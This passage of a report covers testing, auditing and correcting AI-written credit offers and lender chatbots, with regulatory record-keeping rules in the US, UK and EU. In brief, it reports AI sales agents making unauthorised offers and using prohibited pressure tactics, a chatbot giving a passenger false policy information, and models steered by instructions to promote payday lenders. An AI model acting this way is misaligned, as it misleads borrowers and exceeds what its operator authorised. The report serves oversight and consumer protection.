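| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

These error rates don't apply to credit offers, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only families, the nine best models passed all 16 tries 83% to 97% of the time. Misreading images matters mainly to a lender that uses a model to check whether the fine print on a banner is readable.

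The pattern of failures carries over better than the failure rates. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 tries right on only about 70% of questions (0.978^16). It actually does so on 92.4%, because its errors tend to fall on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Running many different cases once is the best way to find the constant errors, but finding the intermittent ones requires repeated runs. A lender could run its 3,000 realistic cases once each and a few hundred difficult ones ten times each.

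Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had only one failed question. So a system that handles "No annual fee" correctly might still mishandle "costs nothing to keep in your wallet", and a test with one wording per rule would often miss this. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the detail that had changed. A system could easily make the same mistake with an offer that looks like thousands of others except for one fee.

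A model's settings can also affect its accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of mathematical and rule-following families it got entirely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. If a lender lowers this setting after launch to save money, it is running a system it hasn't tested.

### What failure rate could be acceptable

Regulation Z sets a tolerance for the size of an APR error but does not set a permitted share of unlawful advertisements, so the lender has to choose its own limit on that share. *Selling in the Wild* gives a commercial example of such a limit. It compares a sales agent that dealt with real shoppers to a general frontier model.

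| Failure | Limit | Sales agent | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1% of audited turns | 0.15% | 0.56% |
| Prohibited pressure tactics | 0.1% of turns | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Unauthorised offers | None | 0 | 3 |

A 1% limit on missing APRs would be far too loose for a large email campaign. A limit of zero is a sensible rule for responding to test results, since any unauthorised offer should stop the launch until somebody finds the cause, but no test can prove that the actual rate is zero.

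Different parts of an offer need different error limits. If code inserts the APR, a single missing APR in testing means there is a bug, which the lender should fix before doing any statistics. For triggers that the model creates in its own sentences, a limit of 1 in 1,000 after checking is demanding but measurable. A limit that low would mean little for misleading impressions, because if two lawyers disagree about one text in ten, they can't establish that only one in 1,000 is misleading. The lender would do better to have them discuss every doubtful text and turn the answers into new rules.

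### Comparison with human-written copy

A system that makes some errors might still be worth launching if people make more. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for human-written credit offers, and Burns doesn't give one for the banks she describes.

For its *AI Compliance Benchmark Report* (2026), ComplyAuto ran real dealership advertisements from 17 US states through its own checker and had a reviewer label the findings. It counted an average of 4.4 genuine legal issues per advertisement, about 2.4 of them clear violations. Almost any careful system would improve on that rate if it were typical, but the figure is rough. ComplyAuto sells the checker, its count includes "arguable" issues and issues unrelated to credit, and it doesn't explain how it chose the advertisements.

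A lender can run its own comparison by giving its copywriters and the system the same requests and product data, mixing the resulting offers, and having lawyers mark which ones break a rule without knowing who wrote them. If the copywriters break a rule in 5% of offers and the system in 1%, about 285 offers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the lender would need about 4,700 from each for the same chance, and few lenders would pay for that much legal review.

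A model with a lower error rate than a marketing team can still produce more unlawful offers, because it usually writes many more. A team that writes 200 offers a year and gets 5% of them wrong produces 10 unlawful ones, while a system that writes 50,000 and gets 0.1% wrong produces 50. But one of the team's 10 might go to 100,000 people, while each of the system's 50 might reach a single customer. The lender should therefore compare the share of offers that break a rule, the number of people who receive them, and how much each person could lose by relying on one.

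## Supervising the system once customers see it

A launch test covers the requests a lender expected and the rates at the time. After launch, customers ask about other things, rates change, and the supplier may update the model. The lender has to keep checking what the system writes, and it needs a way to find and correct offers that are wrong.

### What to record

An examiner may ask a year later whether an offer was true and complete on the day a customer saw it. To answer, the lender needs more than the words. For the card email, a useful record might be:

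```
text       "No annual fee. 22.99% variable APR. 3% fee on..."
shown      8 December 2026, by email, with an image of the layout
request    "a short, friendly email to new customers..."
product    card terms, version 31 (22.99% APR from 1 November)
rules      US open-end advertising rules in force on 8 December
system     versions of the model, prompt, settings and checker
verdicts   checker: pass; human reviewer: not sampled
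```

The product line matters because "22.99%" can be right one month and wrong the next. In OMB.report's *Mortgage Acts and Practices (Regulation N) 12 CFR 1014*, the FTC says that to judge whether a company misrepresented its mortgage loans, it has to see both the communication and the products available when it ran. Version numbers also help the lender. If version 31 turns out to have the wrong fee, one search finds every email, chat and call that used it.

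For a chatbot, the lender should keep the whole conversation, because a reviewer can't tell which product "Yes, that one has no fee" refers to without the question before it. These records contain details of people's income and debts, so the lender also has to delete them on schedule and restrict who can read them.

### What US law requires lenders to keep

US law requires no records for most credit advertising. The CFPB's *§ 1026.25 Record retention* requires creditors to keep evidence of compliance with Regulation Z for two years, but it excepts the advertising rules in sections 1026.16 and 1026.24, so a bank could delete a card email the day after sending it without breaking the section. The CFPB's *§ 1013.8 Record retention* has the same exception for lease advertisements.

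The exception does not mention section 1026.26, which covers spoken answers about the cost of credit. Read literally, the rule makes a lender keep evidence of what its voice agent told a caller who asked about the APR, but not of what the same agent said on a sales call. The CFPB generally accepts records with enough information to reconstruct a disclosure. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, a lender can't reconstruct what a language model said from the prompt alone and should keep the recording.

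Mortgage advertising has stricter record-keeping rules under Regulation N, which bans misrepresentations about mortgage terms. The regulation covers non-bank lenders and brokers, among others, but not banks. Under *§ 1014.5*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, those covered must keep copies of all "materially different" commercial communications for 24 months after last using them, along with sales scripts, training materials and documents describing the products on offer. Failing to keep these records is itself a violation.

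That wording suits a company with a handful of scripts. If a model writes 50,000 mortgage emails, storing them all is easier than deciding which differences are material. A system prompt that tells a voice agent what to offer and how to answer objections closely resembles a sales script, so a mortgage broker should keep every version.

| Text | Rule | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Banner for a car loan, or an email about a card | Regulation Z | Nothing |
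| Spoken answer about the cost of credit | Regulation Z | Evidence of compliance, two years |
| Table of terms on a card's application page | Regulation Z | Evidence of compliance, two years |
| Non-bank mortgage advertisement | Regulation N | Communications, scripts and product documents, 24 months |
| Offer to consumers the lender has prescreened | Regulation B | The text, the selection criteria and any complaints, 25 months |

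The eCFR's *§ 1015.9 Recordkeeping and compliance requirements* makes companies that offer to help people in trouble with their mortgages keep copies of written communications with individual consumers for 24 months. Regulation Z has no such rule for a chatbot that sells car loans, but the lender should keep those conversations anyway, because without them it can't find any customers it misled.

### How many conversations to read

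Suppose a chatbot makes an unlawful offer in one of every 500 conversations, and a reviewer reads conversations picked at random. The chance that *n* conversations include at least one bad offer is 1 − 0.998^*n*. To make that chance 95%:

```
0.998^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) = 1,497 (rounded up)
```

The formula is the same as in the launch test, but customers now receive the errors while the reviewer looks for them. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations a day needs 30 working days to read 1,497. If the chatbot has 5,000 conversations on each of those days, about 300 customers will have received an unlawful offer by then.

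Reviewers can find errors with much less reading if they select the conversations most likely to contain them. For example, if one conversation in 500 contains an error, and all the errors fall in the tenth of conversations that mention a monthly payment, the rate in that group is one in 50.

| What the reviewer reads | Conversations needed | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 1,497 | 30 |
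| Only conversations that mention a payment | 149 | 3 |
| A random sample, by a reviewer who misses 30% of errors | 2,139 | 43 |

The second row depends on the lender having guessed correctly where the errors are. If the errors occur when customers write in Spanish about something other than payments, the reviewer could read payment conversations for a year and find none of them. The reviewer should therefore spend some time on a purely random sample of conversations.

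Code can check some things in every conversation. After a sale, for example, it can compare the APR the chatbot quoted with the one in the contract. A mismatch might reveal that the product file itself was wrong. In Britain, the lender can also check whether at least 51% of borrowers got the representative APR or better.

### Reviewers who approve what the machine approved

The last row of the table is probably more realistic than the first. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target object, much as airport staff search bags. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An error in one conversation out of 500 is even rarer, at 0.2%.

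Wrong suggestions from an AI system can make human reviewers less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82% to about 45%. Checking credit offers is a different skill, and nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on it. But compliance reviewers may be prone to the same mistake, because they also work through a long queue in which the machine is nearly always right.

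Professional reviewers of financial promotions make mistakes even without AI. In May 2026 the FCA reported on ten firms that approve promotions for businesses it has not authorised. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise* (2026), some had approved unsubstantiated claims, and others had relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks. A lender makes much the same mistake if its reviewers trust the checker's "pass" instead of checking the promotion themselves.

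It should help if reviewers decide before seeing the checker's verdict and if the lender limits their queue. Someone who has to clear 400 texts in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, which isn't long enough to look up a fee and work out whether the repayment terms cover the whole loan. The lender can also mix in texts it knows are unlawful, as suggested earlier for checking reviewers' trust in the system, to measure how much reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 28 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

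Even a perfect reviewer would see only a sample of the offers, so human review is a poor way to stop individual errors. It works best for finding new kinds of error that code can check for in future.

### Withdrawing copy when a rate changes

Suppose the card's variable APR rises by a quarter of a point, from 22.99% to 23.24%. That is twice Regulation Z's tolerance, so the old figure is wrong wherever it still appears. Code can update the bank's own web pages from the product file. It can also hold unsent emails and have the system rewrite and recheck them. Partners' websites take longer to update because somebody has to ask each partner to replace its copy, and the bank needs a list of which ads each partner has.

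The bank can't recall emails it has sent to customers. It can reduce the damage by including in each email the date of the rate and a link to the current terms, but including a link doesn't make it acceptable to send a rate that is already out of date.

A customer who was told on Monday that the rate is 22.99% may return to the same chat on Wednesday, after the rate has changed. The model may repeat the old rate because Monday's answer is still in the conversation, even if the system prompt contains the new one. The safest method is to have code insert the current rate and a fixed sentence saying that it has changed since Monday.

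A lender should rehearse withdrawing an offer. It also needs a way to switch the model off and use approved text instead, in case the fault is in the model and not in the rate.

### Correcting errors and telling customers

The $500 fee on the $299 car loan raises its APR from 7.28% to 8.72%. Suppose the product file omitted the fee for three weeks, and the chatbot quoted customers 7.28% in 4,000 conversations. According to the log, 600 of those customers applied and 120 of them borrowed.

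The lender should first stop the chatbot from quoting the loan. The 120 borrowers have lost the most. Refunding the fee would cost $60,000 and give them the APR they were quoted. The other 480 applicants need the correct APR before they sign anything. The remaining 3,400 people can get a short correction if they left contact details. It should give the old APR, the new one and the reason for the change, but leave out any sales pitch, which would make the message another advertisement.

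A correct APR in the contracts would help the lender with the rules on contract disclosures, but the FTC's view, as reported in the Ramey case, is that later paperwork doesn't cure a misleading advertisement.

Under the Truth in Lending Act, a creditor can avoid liability for an error in a loan disclosure if it tells the customer and adjusts the account within 60 days of discovering the error, provided the customer has not already sued or complained in writing. Congress wrote this defence for disclosures in credit transactions, not for advertisements, but 60 days is still a reasonable outer limit for telling people about a chatbot's mistake.

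Blaming the software is unlikely to work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had a screenshot of the chatbot wrongly telling him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight.

### What British regulators found and expect

The FCA has so far avoided writing rules specifically for AI. In December 2025 it said its existing framework could manage the risks of AI in mortgage advice, although some firms had asked for more guidance (Tuahene, 2025, *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks*). At the time, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing to try AI agents with retail customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

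The requested guidance came on 19 October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision, industry contacts and testing programmes for firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists the main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reports that the FCA also saw such overreliance as a risk. One example would be a lender that can't say which version of a model answered a customer last week.

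In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warned of supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 financial companies. This figure is more alarming, but it counts companies rather than wrong answers and covers AI use across the industry, so it can't be turned into an error rate for credit offers.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for AI agents that act for customers as well as inform them. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, describes the FCA's main concern as agents that start transactions quickly and at scale, including by arranging borrowing. Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, even if another company supplied the system. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy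 an agent has and what controls are needed to manage its risks "in real time". A reviewer who takes 30 days to find an error can't provide real-time control, so a lender would have to rely on code and automatic checks for that.

The statement also affects general assistants. A business that calls itself a technology provider still needs FCA authorisation if its agent carries out activities such as credit broking or financial promotion. In July the FCA was already considering whether to oversee assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. For now it wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their financial information, backed by safeguards, but a disclaimer would not correct a wrong APR.

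### The American and European positions

The United States has no federal rule specifically for lenders' chatbots. In a 2023 report, the CFPB estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave inaccurate information. The CFPB has since cut back its supervision, so the warning is now useful mainly as an interpretation of existing law.

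Some states have gone further. A Utah law in force since 2024 bars companies from defending against a consumer protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the statement. Companies must also tell customers they are dealing with AI if the customers clearly ask. Maine passed a law in 2025 requiring businesses to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might mistake it for a person. Neither law sets an error rate or requires sampling. New York has so far only asked for information.

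EU Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers financial contracts sold at a distance. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the customer has a right to human intervention before agreeing to the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person who responds must use the same language as the pre-contract information, so a lender that uses a model to sell in twelve languages needs staff who can speak all twelve.

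It is less clear how far this right extends to ordinary consumer loans. The directive largely does not apply where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, as the Consumer Credit Directive does. The Consumer Credit Directive separately gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. A cautious lender would let customers speak to an employee in both situations. The employee also needs the log and the product file, since an employee who can see only the chatbot's answer will probably repeat it.

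### Testing live assistants from outside

Consumer bodies can test live assistants by asking questions as customers would. In 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools, and experts marked the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, but these scores measure quality, not the share of answers that were true. One question overstated the annual limit for tax-free savings accounts by £5,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the error.

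In a larger test of news answers that year, journalists from 22 public broadcasters examined about 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant problem in 45%. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often live assistants misstate the cost of borrowing or leave out a required credit disclosure. The savings question is the closest evidence, because a borrower might similarly ask about "the card with no fees" when the card has a fee. The models tested have since changed, and current ones may well do better.

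Live tests cover what laboratory benchmarks leave out, such as the company's real instructions, the web pages the assistant finds, and whether a link to the terms works on a phone. Wu and colleagues, for example, wrote their own instructions, which led models to promote payday lenders. Their experiment shows how models respond to such instructions, but only a test of live products could show whether borrowers get those recommendations.

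An outside tester can't see why an answer was wrong, or change one fee and ask again under the same conditions. The product may also change between two questions. The samples are small, so if an assistant gets four of 40 borrowing questions wrong, its true error rate on similar questions could be from about 3% to 24%. Researchers in a laboratory can run thousands of cases and change one detail at a time, which is how they tell whether the assistant lacked a document or failed to apply it.

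A lender can send test customers through its own live chatbot with questions about real loans, then use the log to replay each wrong answer with the same prompt, model version and product data. If the error comes back, engineers can change one input at a time until it disappears. If it doesn't, they can run the conversation a few hundred times to find out how often the error occurs.
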